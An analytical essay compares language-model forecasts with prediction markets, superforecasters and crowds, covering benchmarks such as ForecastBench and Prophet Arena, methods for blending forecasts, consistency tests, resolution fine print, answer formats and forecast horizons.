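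This helps explain why ForecastBench entries do worst against the market when its price is close to 0% or 100%. A system that copied the price on those questions and made its own forecasts on the rest would avoid most of those losses and give up very little.

A lead over the market on one set of questions does not carry over to another. A forecaster who corrects half of every pricing error will have a large lead where prices are often 15 points wrong, but almost none where they are usually 2 points wrong.

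### Testing whether a forecast adds information

A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still be useful. Suppose two kinds of event are equally common, one with an 80% chance of happening and the other with a 60% chance. The market prices both at 70%. A model's forecasts distinguish the two kinds but are 20 points too low, at 60% and 40%.

| | Likelier events | Less likely events | Expected Brier score |
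|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 80% | 60% | 0.200 |
| Market price | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Model | 60% | 40% | 0.240 |
| 80% market, 20% model | 68% | 64% | 0.208 |

The model scores 0.03 worse than the market, but a blend of the two scores 0.002 better than the market. Also correcting the model's 20-point bias would recover the true probabilities exactly.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) gives the general rule for blending a model's forecast with the market price. Let *d* be the model's forecast minus the price, and *e* the price minus the outcome. The best weight for the model is −E[*de*] ÷ E[*d*²], where E means the average over questions, and the blend improves on the price by (E[*de*])² ÷ E[*d*²]. A model that disagrees with the market is therefore useful only if its forecast tends to be below the price when the price is too high, and above it when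 the price is too low. In the example, E[*de*] is −0.01 and E[*d*²] is 0.05, so the weight is 20% and the gain is 0.002.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved questions with four open-weight models from OpenAI and Meta. The models saw only the question, the date and the resolution criteria. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecast from a market, crowd or statistical model. Even so, adding the four models' forecasts to it improved it by 3.35%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%. The table shows the Brier scores for the markets and crowds.

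| Source | Existing forecast | With the models added |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| ForecastBench crowd questions | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| INFER, a crowd forecasting site | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |

The improvement on Polymarket was not statistically significant. Within each source, the models also helped less on questions with more traders or forecasters. Their combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. This may be because the price in a large market already reflects most of the information in a model's forecast. But busy markets differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the study cannot show that the number of traders is the cause.

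Showing the models the existing forecast before they answered roughly halved the improvement they could make to it, from 0.0015 Brier points to 0.0007. To improve on a market price, it is therefore better to get the model's forecast without showing it the price, then combine the two. Showing the model the price may still help someone who wants a single good answer directly from the model. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), models predicted whether company executives would use particular words on earnings calls, and giving them the market price and asking for a revision made their forecasts better calibrated.

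The improvement is still uncertain. Tiwari and colleagues set aside 1,173 later questions as a check and found a similar gain of 0.0023, but the interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero. The models also made their forecasts after the events had happened, so their training data could have contained hints about the outcomes.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reports a more pessimistic result. It fits a logistic regression that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds the LLM's forecast and measures how much the average log score improves. Even a useless forecast improves the score by about 1 ÷ (2 × the number of questions), so the analysis subtracts that amount.

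Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the average improvement from a model was 0.0012, which is like raising the probability of the actual outcome from 70% to 70.1%. This average did not rise as developers released newer models. In the 2024 round, the average improvement from an individual superforecaster was 0.091, which is like raising that probability from 70% to 76.7%.

The superforecasters probably added more information than the models, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. The market's Brier score on the superforecasters' questions is 0.131 in the analysis and 0.100 in Dominus, probably because the analysis uses the freeze value and Dominus uses the due-date price. If so, the superforecasters had up to ten days of news that the reference price did not reflect, and some of the information they added was this news. Their median forecast beats the freeze value by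 0.044 Brier points and the due-date price by 0.017.

Most of the models in the analysis could not search for news. Systems from outside teams, many of which can, added 0.0040 on average, but that result disappears without the single best round. The superforecaster figure is based on only 23 people and 56 questions. When the analysis scored both groups on those same questions, the superforecasters' advantage was 0.087, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

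The Bridgewater system gives better evidence that search matters. Alur and colleagues tested it on 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets. It did slightly worse than the market, but averaging the two forecasts, with about a third of the weight on the system, did better than the market alone. Tiwari and colleagues' models, which had no access to news, added almost nothing to Polymarket's forecasts. Most of what an AI system can add to a heavily traded market's forecasts probably comes from search, though the two studies used different models and different questions.

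### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena is a benchmark built on Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. It adds 20 events a day and gives every model the same news summaries and the same market prices. Yang and colleagues reported on 23 models and 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Each event could contain many Yes/No markets, such as one for each team that might win a championship.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best Brier score, 0.184, and the market scored 0.187. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.006, so this is at best weak evidence that GPT-5 beat the market. Every model had the market price in its prompt, so a model that copied it would have scored 0.187. xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.189 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.194, so both would have done better by copying the price.

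Yang and colleagues tested models on a sample of 100 events, with and without market prices and news. Models given prices but no news scored almost as well as models given both, and models given neither scored worst. The models' performance in the main results therefore depended mostly on the prices, as did that of ForecastBench's baseline models.

The benchmark also measures whether a model's forecasts would make money. It bets $1 on each market, choosing whichever of Yes or No looks like better value. GPT-5 got back an average of 94 cents per dollar, and no model broke even.

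A forecaster can match the market's Brier score and still lose money, because small pricing errors affect returns more on cheap contracts. A dollar spent on a contract with price *q* and true chance *p* returns *p* ÷ *q* dollars on average. If the price is 5 cents and the true chance is 4%, the buyer gets back 80 cents. If the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 49%, the buyer gets back 98 cents. The pricing error is one percentage point in both cases, so its effect on the Brier score is the same.

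The betting rule also requires a bet on every market, however little the forecaster disagrees with the price. If a forecaster agrees exactly with the price, Yes and No have equal expected value, and the rule buys Yes. The market's "return" of 90 cents is therefore roughly what someone would get by buying Yes on every market, and GPT-5's better return does not show that it could trade profitably. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models trade on Kalshi and Polymarket and can search all of Polymarket for opportunities. This is closer to real trading, but profits depend on choosing markets as well as on forecasting.

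Several models scored better than the market when an event was far off, but the market was more accurate in the last hours. Some sports markets stay open during the match, when traders can see the score but a model has only an earlier news summary. Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the final three hours for this reason. Sports made up 76% of the events, so the overall result is weak evidence about politics or economics.

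Prophet Arena's scores also look misleadingly similar to those from another study of prediction markets. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models only the question for each of 3,000 resolved Polymarket markets. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 on the later half of them, almost the same as the 0.184 GPT-5 scored in Prophet Arena with news and prices. Because the questions differ, these scores do not show which model is better. On Li and colleagues' questions, always giving the overall share of Yes outcomes would have scored 0.216. They did not collect market prices, so we cannot tell from their results how far the models were from the market.

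### Federal Reserve decisions

The *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. Good Judgment summarized the results in July 2026. The test covered meetings from November 2024 onwards and restricted the AI system to earlier information. The system did about as well as the market, but the newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgment "to see where the market errs and improve upon it".

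The system's explanations suggest why the scores were so close. For the April 2026 meeting, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it started from Polymarket and from a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities. A system like this will nearly match the market whether or not it understands monetary policy.

Superforecasters have a better record against the market on these decisions. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, the *Financial Times* found them 30% more accurate than futures markets on average in 2024–2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes a *Financial Times* journalist who found they were also ahead in 2023. Futures prices include some compensation for risk, so probabilities derived from them are not pure forecasts, which may explain part of the gap.

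The Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting shows how small the differences in score can be. Superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the AI system was below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters got a perfect Brier score of 0, only slightly better than the 0.0064 for a forecast of 92% or the 0.0144 for one of 88%. They also took a large risk, since a 100% forecast gets an infinitely bad log score if it is wrong.

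The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the comparison could include only about 14 decisions. Many of these were almost certain beforehand, and the ranking may depend on two or three surprises. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Good Judgment found only 25 recent meetings of four central banks for which both it and Polymarket had forecasts.

Good Judgment also argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers will repeat the market's overreactions. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures traders decided that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The argument applies to a system that only copies the market, but not to one that starts from the price and departs from it when there is good evidence. The superforecaster who agreed with the 36% price seems to have taken the latter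 approach too.

*Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) describes a study that found Kalshi more accurate than professional forecasters. A perfect record can still be beaten, because a count of correct calls doesn't measure confidence. A market that gives the right decision a 60% probability every time and one that gives it 99% both have perfect records, but their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.0001 (lower is better).

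### How steady a standard the price is

Market prices are generally reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an October 2026 analysis of about a million questions from four platforms. In most areas, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some of the most consequential areas were systematically biased.

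In some fields, the market price is a very demanding standard. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared Kalshi prices with official forecasts for seven US cities. The market was more accurate than the best single public forecast in six of them, and after an hour of trading its typical error was already about 10% smaller across all the cities. Traders can read the official forecasts, so they have the same advantage over forecasters that a model has over traders when it sees the price. But the traders did more than copy the forecasts, because when the two disagreed, the official forecast later moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it.

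Other markets have very little trading. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) counts the trades in each Kalshi market up to the end of 2025. Political markets had the highest median of any subject, at only 127 trades. The median on Polymarket was about eight times higher across the subjects compared. For an AI system, beating a price set by a few dozen trades is much easier than beating a heavily traded market, even if the lead is 0.01 in both cases.

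A market's "crowd" can also be a small group. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that 0.2% of the users of Kalshi's election markets accounted for 78.7% of the money traded. Each of these users had made more than 5,000 trades, which suggests constant attention or automated trading. As a group, they earned 1.5% on the amount they traded, after fees, while less active users lost money on average. To beat such a price, a forecaster has to outperform professional traders and their software rather than the average user.

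Trading fees let small pricing errors persist. If it costs two cents to trade a contract, nobody can profit from correcting a price of 60 cents when the true chance is 61%. But even a two-point error adds only 0.0004 to the market's Brier score. If the superforecasters' measured lead of 0.0173 on ForecastBench is real, prices must typically be at least 13 points wrong, which is more than fees of this size can explain.

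Long delays before settlement can matter more than fees. A trader who pays 95 cents for a nearly certain contract that settles in two years earns about 2.6% a year. Unless the platform pays interest, the trader may prefer to keep the money elsewhere, and the price can stay at 95 cents even if the true chance is 99%. A forecaster with no money at stake can say 99%. This difference may explain part of any lead that forecasters have over real-money prices on distant events.

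AI systems can trade too, as the models in *Prediction Arena* do, so a market price may not reflect human judgment alone. To the extent that their trades move prices, a model that beats the market has beaten a mix of people and other models.

An essay on Econlib, an economics site, goes further, arguing that no single AI system will be smarter than a market that includes many people and many AI systems. The claim is plausible for busy markets, where a system with an advantage can make money until the price reflects that advantage. It is less convincing for markets where too little money is at stake to cover the cost of research, which is where Tiwari and colleagues found that models add most.

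Better AI systems may also gain less from seeing market prices. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) tests this on 58,807 quarterly company earnings results. Adding market data such as the share price reduced the squared error of a simple statistical model by 0.60%, but that of a richer model by only 0.14%, because the richer model had already extracted more from the public record. If the same holds for prediction markets, copying the price will become less of a problem as models improve, because the price will contain less information they lack.

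If AI traders make market prices more accurate, a system that keeps a constant lead over the market is still improving. Suppose the market's average squared error relative to the true probabilities falls from 0.010 to 0.006, and the system's error stays 0.002 lower. The system's error has halved, from 0.008 to 0.004, but its score relative to the market has not changed.

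## Experiments that change the wording, criteria or answer format

Rewording a question can move a forecast by ten percentage points or more, even when the event stays the same. A difference in the detailed resolution criteria can make it a question about a different event, and some answer formats favor humans or AI for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill.

### What wording does to people

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. An event seems more likely when its description spells out the ways it could happen, because this brings more of them to mind. In one experiment, Stanford students gave an average probability of 58% that a random death in the United States had natural causes. Students who judged each category separately gave 22% to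 heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

The theory predicts no such inflation for an event and its opposite. Their probabilities should add up to 100%, and in the early experiments they roughly did.

The possible answers that a question lists or suggests also affect forecasts. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and others how likely the hottest day of the week was to be Sunday. The two events are identical, but the first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. People's answers moved towards one in two with the first wording and one in seven with the second, an effect known as partition dependence. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues found in 2013 that even with money at stake, prices in experimental prediction markets on basketball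 and World Cup football moved towards an equal share for each listed outcome.

Metaculus' question about March 2026 temperatures had four answer bands, so partition dependence would pull forecasts of a record towards 25%. A Yes/No version would pull them towards 50%. If the true chance was 10% and partition dependence moved forecasts a fifth of the way from there to 25% or 50%, people would forecast 13% on the four-band version and 18% on the Yes/No version.

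### Consistency tests on language models

Researchers can run the same kind of test on a model without waiting for outcomes. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, rewrote ForecastBench questions and gave each version to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a separate chat. The model gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and a 10% chance of the death toll reaching "four figures". It gave a 35% chance of China blockading Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance of China not doing so. It also assigned a higher probability to Nvidia's share price falling below $140 (90%) than below $150 (80%).

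Filbry and colleagues found that when they asked related questions in separate chats, their three models contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for almost every type of check. When they put the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller Google model. Yang and colleagues likewise found most models highly consistent in Prophet Arena, where a model forecasts all the outcomes of an event together.

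The study had only ten scenarios per check and counted any discrepancy, however small, as a violation. Some of its paraphrases also differ in meaning. One pair concerned whether courts would "block" or "strike down" restrictions on mail-in ballots, and a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. An older model, Qwen 2.5, gave 70% to the first and 60% to the second. Those answers are sensible, but the study counted them as a violation.

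Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, measured how far a model's probabilities were from adding up to 100%. They took 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026 and used another model to write a negated version of each, plus lists of mutually exclusive outcomes where possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with web search, then forecast each version separately. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation was typically 22 percentage points away from 100% (root mean square). For lists of three or more outcomes, the sum was typically 47 points away.

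Discrepancies like these have a calculable cost. Let *f* be the forecast for the event, *g* the forecast for its negation, and *d* = *f* + *g* − 1 the discrepancy. The negated version implies a forecast of 1 − *g* for the event. Whatever happens,

average Brier score of the two forecasts = Brier score of their midpoint + *d*² ÷ 4.

On the Taiwan question, the two forecasts are 35% and 12%. If there is no blockade, they score 0.123 and 0.014, which average 0.068, while their midpoint of 23.5% scores 0.055. For GPT-5.1, *d*² averaged 0.047, so the midpoint would score 0.012 better on average than a forecast from one wording picked at random. On market questions, the improvement is 0.019, slightly more than the superforecasters' lead over the market price on ForecastBench.

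Much of this inconsistency is random, because a model can also give different answers to the same wording on different runs. Averaging ten runs of each question improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 6.6%. It also reduced the two kinds of violation that Yuan and colleagues tracked in this test, by 42% and 53%. Roughly half of the inconsistency therefore remained after averaging had removed most of the run-to-run noise. Zhu and Griffiths' *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) describes two similar theories of human judgment, in which people start from a coherent underlying probability and distort it through noisy sampling.

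The table compares the human and model effects. The paraphrase figure comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which tested OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The last row is about advice rather than forecasts. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) used prompts that described the same odds in terms of either gains or losses.

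| Change to the question | Who answered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One category split into three | Students, 1994 | Total rises from 58% to 73% |
| Event and its negation | GPT-5.1 with search, 2026 | Total misses 100% by about 22 points |
| Three or more exclusive outcomes | GPT-5.1 with search, 2026 | Total misses 100% by about 47 points |
| Paraphrase | o1-mini, 2024 | Over half of pairs at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60% |
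| Gain or loss framing | Three models, 2026 | 34% of recommendations change, or 7% if the prompt gives both probabilities |

These figures do not show that models are more sensitive to wording than people. The students' 15 points are a difference between group averages, where individual noise mostly cancels out. The figures for GPT-5.1 include noise in both directions. They also come from squared errors, so they do not show whether its totals were usually too high, as people's are. A fair comparison would require asking people and models the same reworded questions.

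### Consistency and accuracy

Irrelevant context can also make a model's forecasts less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as the next day's return falling in a given range. They measured incoherence by how far at least one of the 14 probabilities would have to move to make the whole set consistent. This ranged from 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

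The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but a model can be coherent and wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase tests. In their data, failing the negation test was associated with worse Brier scores on one question set (a correlation of 0.60) and better ones on another (−0.36). Failing tests of conditional probabilities was more reliably associated with worse scores, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71.

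Forcing forecasts to be consistent does not make them much more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest consistent set, its Brier score improved by only 2.8%. An off-the-shelf language model that reconciled the forecasts made them perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate. A model trained for the task, which read GPT-5.1's reasoning on every version of a question, improved the score by 9.3%. The reasoning matters because arithmetic can only detect that two forecasts conflict, while the evidence behind them can help identify which one is wrong. Conversely, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts made it more consistent, although consistency was not the goal.

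### How the fine print decides a score

Metaculus' question on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk required rulings against the designation under two statutes to resolve No. If a court had blocked the designation under only one, the question would have resolved Yes, though somebody who read only the headline might have expected No.

The tournament participant who corrected a mistake about the courts' powers moved from 14% to 43%. The question resolved Yes, so the correction improved the participant's Brier score by 0.41 and log score by 1.12. A more confident reader who said 2% would have scored worse than a 43% forecast by 0.64 on the Brier score and 3.07 on the log score. The Brier penalty is about half again as large for this reader, while the log penalty is almost three times as large.

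Forecasts of 14% and 43% differ by 112 head-to-head points. Averaged over the 99 shared questions of the spring 2026 contest, that is 1.13 points per question, almost as large as the Pros' 1.25-point lead. One such misreading in a team's median could therefore have substantially changed how close the contest looked.

Even careful readers sometimes disagree about what happened. In June 2025, Volodymyr Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news reports called a suit. Polymarket had a market on whether he would wear a suit before July. After a dispute, holders of the cryptocurrency token used to settle such cases voted, and the market resolved No. A forecaster who had put 90% on Yes would have received a Brier score of 0.81, instead of the 0.01 they would have received if it had resolved Yes.

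Subtracting the market's score removes some of this bad luck if traders were surprised too. But during a dispute, the price mainly reflects how traders expect the vote to go. A model that copies the price benefits from that information, unlike a person who studies the photographs.

In *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui complain that forecasting benchmarks often report average scores without specifying how the definition of each outcome affects those scores. They propose a system that records how each forecast relates to the possible endpoints, but they have tested it on only 24 past events, with inconclusive results.

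### What annulment leaves out

Metaculus annulled 30 questions in spring 2026, and only the bots had answered 29 of them. Those 29 were 13% of the 227 bot-only questions, whereas one of the 100 questions shared with the Pros was annulled. If annulments had been random, the chance of one or none among the shared questions would have been less than one in a thousand.

The Pros may have spotted flaws early enough for Metaculus to clarify the wording, or staff may have checked the shared questions more carefully. Either way, the contest hardly tested how Pros and bots handle vague criteria, which could favor either side. Experienced forecasters may be better at guessing how an administrator will rule, but bots can compare a long set of rules with the news without tiring.

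Annulment also changes the best forecast. Suppose a question has a 36% chance of resolving Yes, a 54% chance of resolving No and a 10% chance of being annulled. Only Yes and No resolutions count, so the forecast with the best expected score is 0.36 ÷ 0.90, or 40%.

### Results by answer format

The bot team nearly tied the Pros overall in spring 2026, trailing them on two formats and leading on the third. The table gives the team's average head-to-head scores, where a negative number means the Pros did better.

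| Format | Shared questions, spring 2026 | Spring 2026 | Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 63 | −2.5 | −14.8 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −5.0 | −32.9 |
| Numeric | 27, of which 21 continuous | +3.5 | −23.2 |

The numeric score seems to cover only the 21 continuous questions, where the answer can take any value in a range. If so, the overall score of −1.25 means that the other six numeric questions averaged about +1. Without the continuous questions, the Pros' lead would have been about 2.5 points, twice the published figure.

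None of the spring scores is clearly different from zero. If scores vary within each format as much as they did overall, the margin of error is about 4.5 points for binary questions, 8 for continuous and 14 for multiple choice. Metaculus warns against putting much weight on these comparisons. The bots were also weakest on multiple choice in Q1 2025, when Metaculus introduced the format, so the weakness may be real, but nine questions are too few to tell whether it has persisted. The improvement since Q2 2025 is easier to believe because it appears in all three formats and ranges from 12 to 28 points.

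The scoring rule for multiple-choice questions can also change the comparison. Merkle and Hartman describe how the ACE tournament mixed questions with two to five options, some of them in a natural order. On the March temperature question, the correct answer was "2nd–3rd warmest". Suppose one forecaster gave that band 60% and "warmest" 40%, while another gave it 60% and "outside top 10" 40%. Both would get the same score under the usual Brier and log rules. A Brier score for ordered options averages the scores from every way of splitting the ordered list in two. Under that rule, the first forecaster scores 0.11 and the second 0.21, where lower is better. A model and a crowd with identical log scores could therefore have very different scores under ACE's rules.

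### Points from the numeric interface

When Metaculus asks about a count, such as monthly aircraft deliveries, in a continuous question, bots can put all their probability on whole numbers, while people have to draw a smooth curve. Metaculus calls this kind of bot forecast a "porcupine distribution".

Suppose the possible answers run from 0 to 50 and the platform divides the range into steps of 0.25. A person's smooth curve spreads the probability around each whole number over four steps, while a bot puts it all on one. Whatever the answer is, the bot has given it four times as much probability, so its log score is ln 4 = 1.39 better. This is the same gain as moving from 20% to 80% on an event that happens, but it doesn't come from better information about aircraft.

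Metaculus converts such questions when it notices them. But the comparison included only 21 continuous questions, so one or two that it missed could have produced the bots' 3.5-point lead if most of the team used spikes. The developer of GreeneiBot2, the tournament winner, says the bot builds spikes into its numeric forecasts. This can be legitimate, because some quantities do tend to land on round numbers.

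Under a second rule, Metaculus rejects a numeric forecast that puts almost no probability inside the question's range. For example, a bot might forecast Tesla's quarterly deliveries in thousands when the question counts single vehicles. Its forecast would be rejected, and it would score zero on that question instead of losing hundreds of points. The rule applies to people too, but it probably helps bots more, because a person looking at a chart of the range would notice the wrong units. Rejections mostly affected Metaculus' own bots running weaker models, so they are unlikely to have changed the team result much.

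### Prediction intervals without a human baseline

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numeric questions with a simpler format. The model searches a fixed collection of news articles, then gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. No model reached 90%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with 79.1% of true values inside its ranges, followed by xAI's Grok 4 with 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%.

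A model's ranges could contain every answer if they were very wide, so the benchmark also has a score that penalizes width. If the true value *y* lies between the bounds *l* and *u*, the score is ln(*u* ÷ *l*), and lower is better. If *y* is below the range, the score increases by 20 × ln(*l* ÷ *y*), with a matching penalty for values above it. For example, the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply was 117.6 million ounces. A range of 100 to 150 would score 0.41, and a narrower range of 130 to 150, which misses the true value, would score 2.15.

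A units mistake that puts a forecast off by a factor of 1,000 adds a penalty of about 138 to that question's score on QuantSightBench. GPT-5.4's average score was 7.32, and errors of this size on only 50 of the 1,000 questions would produce most of it. The models did do worst on very large quantities, where such mistakes are most likely. A mistake that scores zero on Metaculus could therefore account for most of a model's score on QuantSightBench.

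Wording also had a clear effect. Removing the 90% target from the request for a range lowered the share of true values inside GPT-5.4's ranges from 75.3% to 68.2% and worsened its average score from 7.32 to 11.44. Claude Opus 4.6's results changed by similar amounts. If people were given the 90% target and a model was asked only for "a range", the model would look considerably more overconfident than it is.

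QuantSightBench has no human forecasts, so it cannot show whether people would do better. Psychologists have long found that people's ranges are also too narrow. Another weakness is that the benchmark generates its questions automatically from news articles. Two of the three examples that Qin and Andriushchenko print had answers that were public before the forecasting period began in September 2025. One was about the climate finance target that countries had agreed in November 2024. Good Judgment reports related problems from its trials of AI-written questions, some of which had ambiguous criteria or relied on data that did not exist.

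### Human scores on questions nobody asked them

Half the questions in ForecastBench's original set for models were combination questions. Each joined two ordinary questions, such as whether the US stock market would reach a record high and whether there would be a recession. The models gave a probability for each of the four possible results: both events, neither, only the first or only the second.

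Karger and colleagues did not ask people these combination questions, because expert forecasters' time is expensive. Instead, they calculated human answers by multiplying the forecasts for the two separate events, as if the events were independent. With combination questions included, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.076, the public 0.096, and GPT-4o, the best model, 0.130. The superforecasters therefore led the best model by 0.054, about twice their 0.026 lead on the ordinary questions.

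Karger and colleagues argue that this method underestimates people, who could have allowed for the connection between the events. Ignoring the connection can worsen the score. If two events each have a 50% chance and always happen together, multiplying gives 25% to each of the four possible outcomes and an average Brier score of 0.188. Someone who knows about the connection would give 50% to "both" and 50% to "neither", for a better score of 0.125.

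But multiplying also guarantees that people's four probabilities add up to 100%, which they might not have done on their own. GPT-5.1's lists of outcomes missed that total by 47 points, and support theory predicts that people would overshoot it as well. Suppose all four results have a true chance of 25% and a forecaster gives each of them 40%. The expected score is 0.0225 worse than if the forecaster had given each 25%. That difference is most of the extra 0.028 that combination questions added to the superforecasters' lead.

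The models had also forecast the separate events, so researchers could multiply those forecasts in the same way and compare the results with the human forecasts. Without that step, the wider gap is weak evidence that 2024 models were worse than people at reasoning about connected events. ForecastBench's recent question sets no longer include combination questions, so its 2026 results don't have this problem.

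### What a matched question needs

Human and AI forecasters both need the complete text, including the resolution criteria, the fine print and any clarification that the organizers add later. They also need the same rule for conflicts between the headline and the criteria. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the criteria take priority, and human forecasters should get the same instruction. But identical text doesn't guarantee equally careful reading. The public in ForecastBench had an hour for 20 questions, or three minutes each, which leaves little time for legal detail.

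The answer options must have the same number, order and units for humans and AI, and any stated confidence level must also match. For numeric questions, organizers can convert all forecasts to the same steps before scoring, which removes the advantage of spikes. They should also decide in advance whether an impossible forecast scores zero or receives the full penalty.

Related questions should also be presented the same way to Pros and bots. A Pro who sees four questions about one company can make the answers consistent, but a bot that handles each question in a separate session cannot. Organizers can show both sides either the whole group or one question at a time. If they have the resources, they can also ask both sides two wordings of each question and score the midpoint of the two forecasts, which reduces the effect of any single phrase on either side's score.

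## Repeated forecasts over time: matching horizons and dates

Comparisons of human and AI forecasts often mix up three dates: when the forecaster last had new information, when they made the forecast, and when the outcome was determined. Studies usually measure the horizon from the forecast to the outcome, which ignores how old the forecaster's information was.

Suppose a model has training data up to the end of October 2025 and no web access. On 1 March 2026 it forecasts an election on 1 April. The official horizon is one month, but the election is five months after the model's latest information. For a person who reads the news on 1 March, the gap is one month. Giving the model a search tool removes most of that difference.

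The outcome date can also mislead. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav found that some Metaculus forecasts had negative horizons. Metaculus had backdated the resolution of those questions so that nobody gained by forecasting while the event was unfolding. The late forecasts were still in the data, so niplav removed them.

### How the deadline changes the score

Suppose a minister has the same chance of resigning in each month they remain in office, and a 30% chance of resigning within twelve months. The chance of no resignation in a year is 0.7, so the chance of none in three months is the fourth root of 0.7, or 0.915. That leaves an 8.5% chance of a resignation within three months. For a deadline *t* months away, the chance of a resignation is 1 − 0.7^(*t*/12).

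| Deadline | Chance of the event | Perfect forecaster's expected Brier score | Extra error from assuming twice the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.9% | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| 3 months | 8.5% | 0.078 | 0.006 |
| 12 months | 30% | 0.210 | 0.044 |
| 2 years | 51% | 0.250 | 0.062 |
| 5 years | 83% | 0.140 | 0.020 |

Moving the deadline from twelve months to three cuts a perfect forecaster's expected score from 0.21 to 0.078. If people scored 0.22 on the twelve-month question and a model scored 0.10 on the three-month one, the people's score would be 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster's and the model's would be 0.022 worse, even though the model would look more than twice as good on the raw scores.

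A longer horizon does not always make a question harder. In this example, uncertainty peaks at about two years, because after that the event becomes more likely than not. For other questions, the horizon hardly matters. Whether a share price will be higher than today is close to a coin flip both a week and several months ahead.

The last column shows the scoring penalty for misjudging how likely the minister is to resign. A forecaster who thinks resignations happen at twice the true rate gives a probability of 51% instead of 30% for the year, and 16% instead of 8.5% for three months. The penalty for this misjudgment is about seven times as large on the longer question. The gap in scores between a good and a bad forecaster therefore also depends on the deadline, and a difficulty adjustment does not correct for this.

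### Human accuracy as the deadline approaches

niplav analyzed about 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record their predictions. On any one question, forecasts closer to the resolution were generally more accurate. Across all questions together, though, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was almost zero, at 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.

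A later analysis of PredictionBook, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, even found better scores for long-range forecasts. The mean Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead.

These findings are compatible because people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose forecasts of a close court case score 0.25 a month before the ruling and 0.16 a week before. Forecasts on whether a stable country will split up within ten years might score 0.04 at the start and 0.01 near the end. Forecasts on both questions become more accurate over time, but the long-range forecasts still score better on average. The PredictionBook analysis suggests this explanation, an example of Simpson's paradox. It also found that people overestimated the chance of Yes, especially at long horizons.

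In the geopolitical tournaments, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. On those questions, the superforecasters' skill more than made up for having 200 fewer days of news. AI Impacts warns that this may not hold for other subjects, because information about the weather goes out of date in days, while information about the climate lasts for decades.

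### Language models over the life of a market

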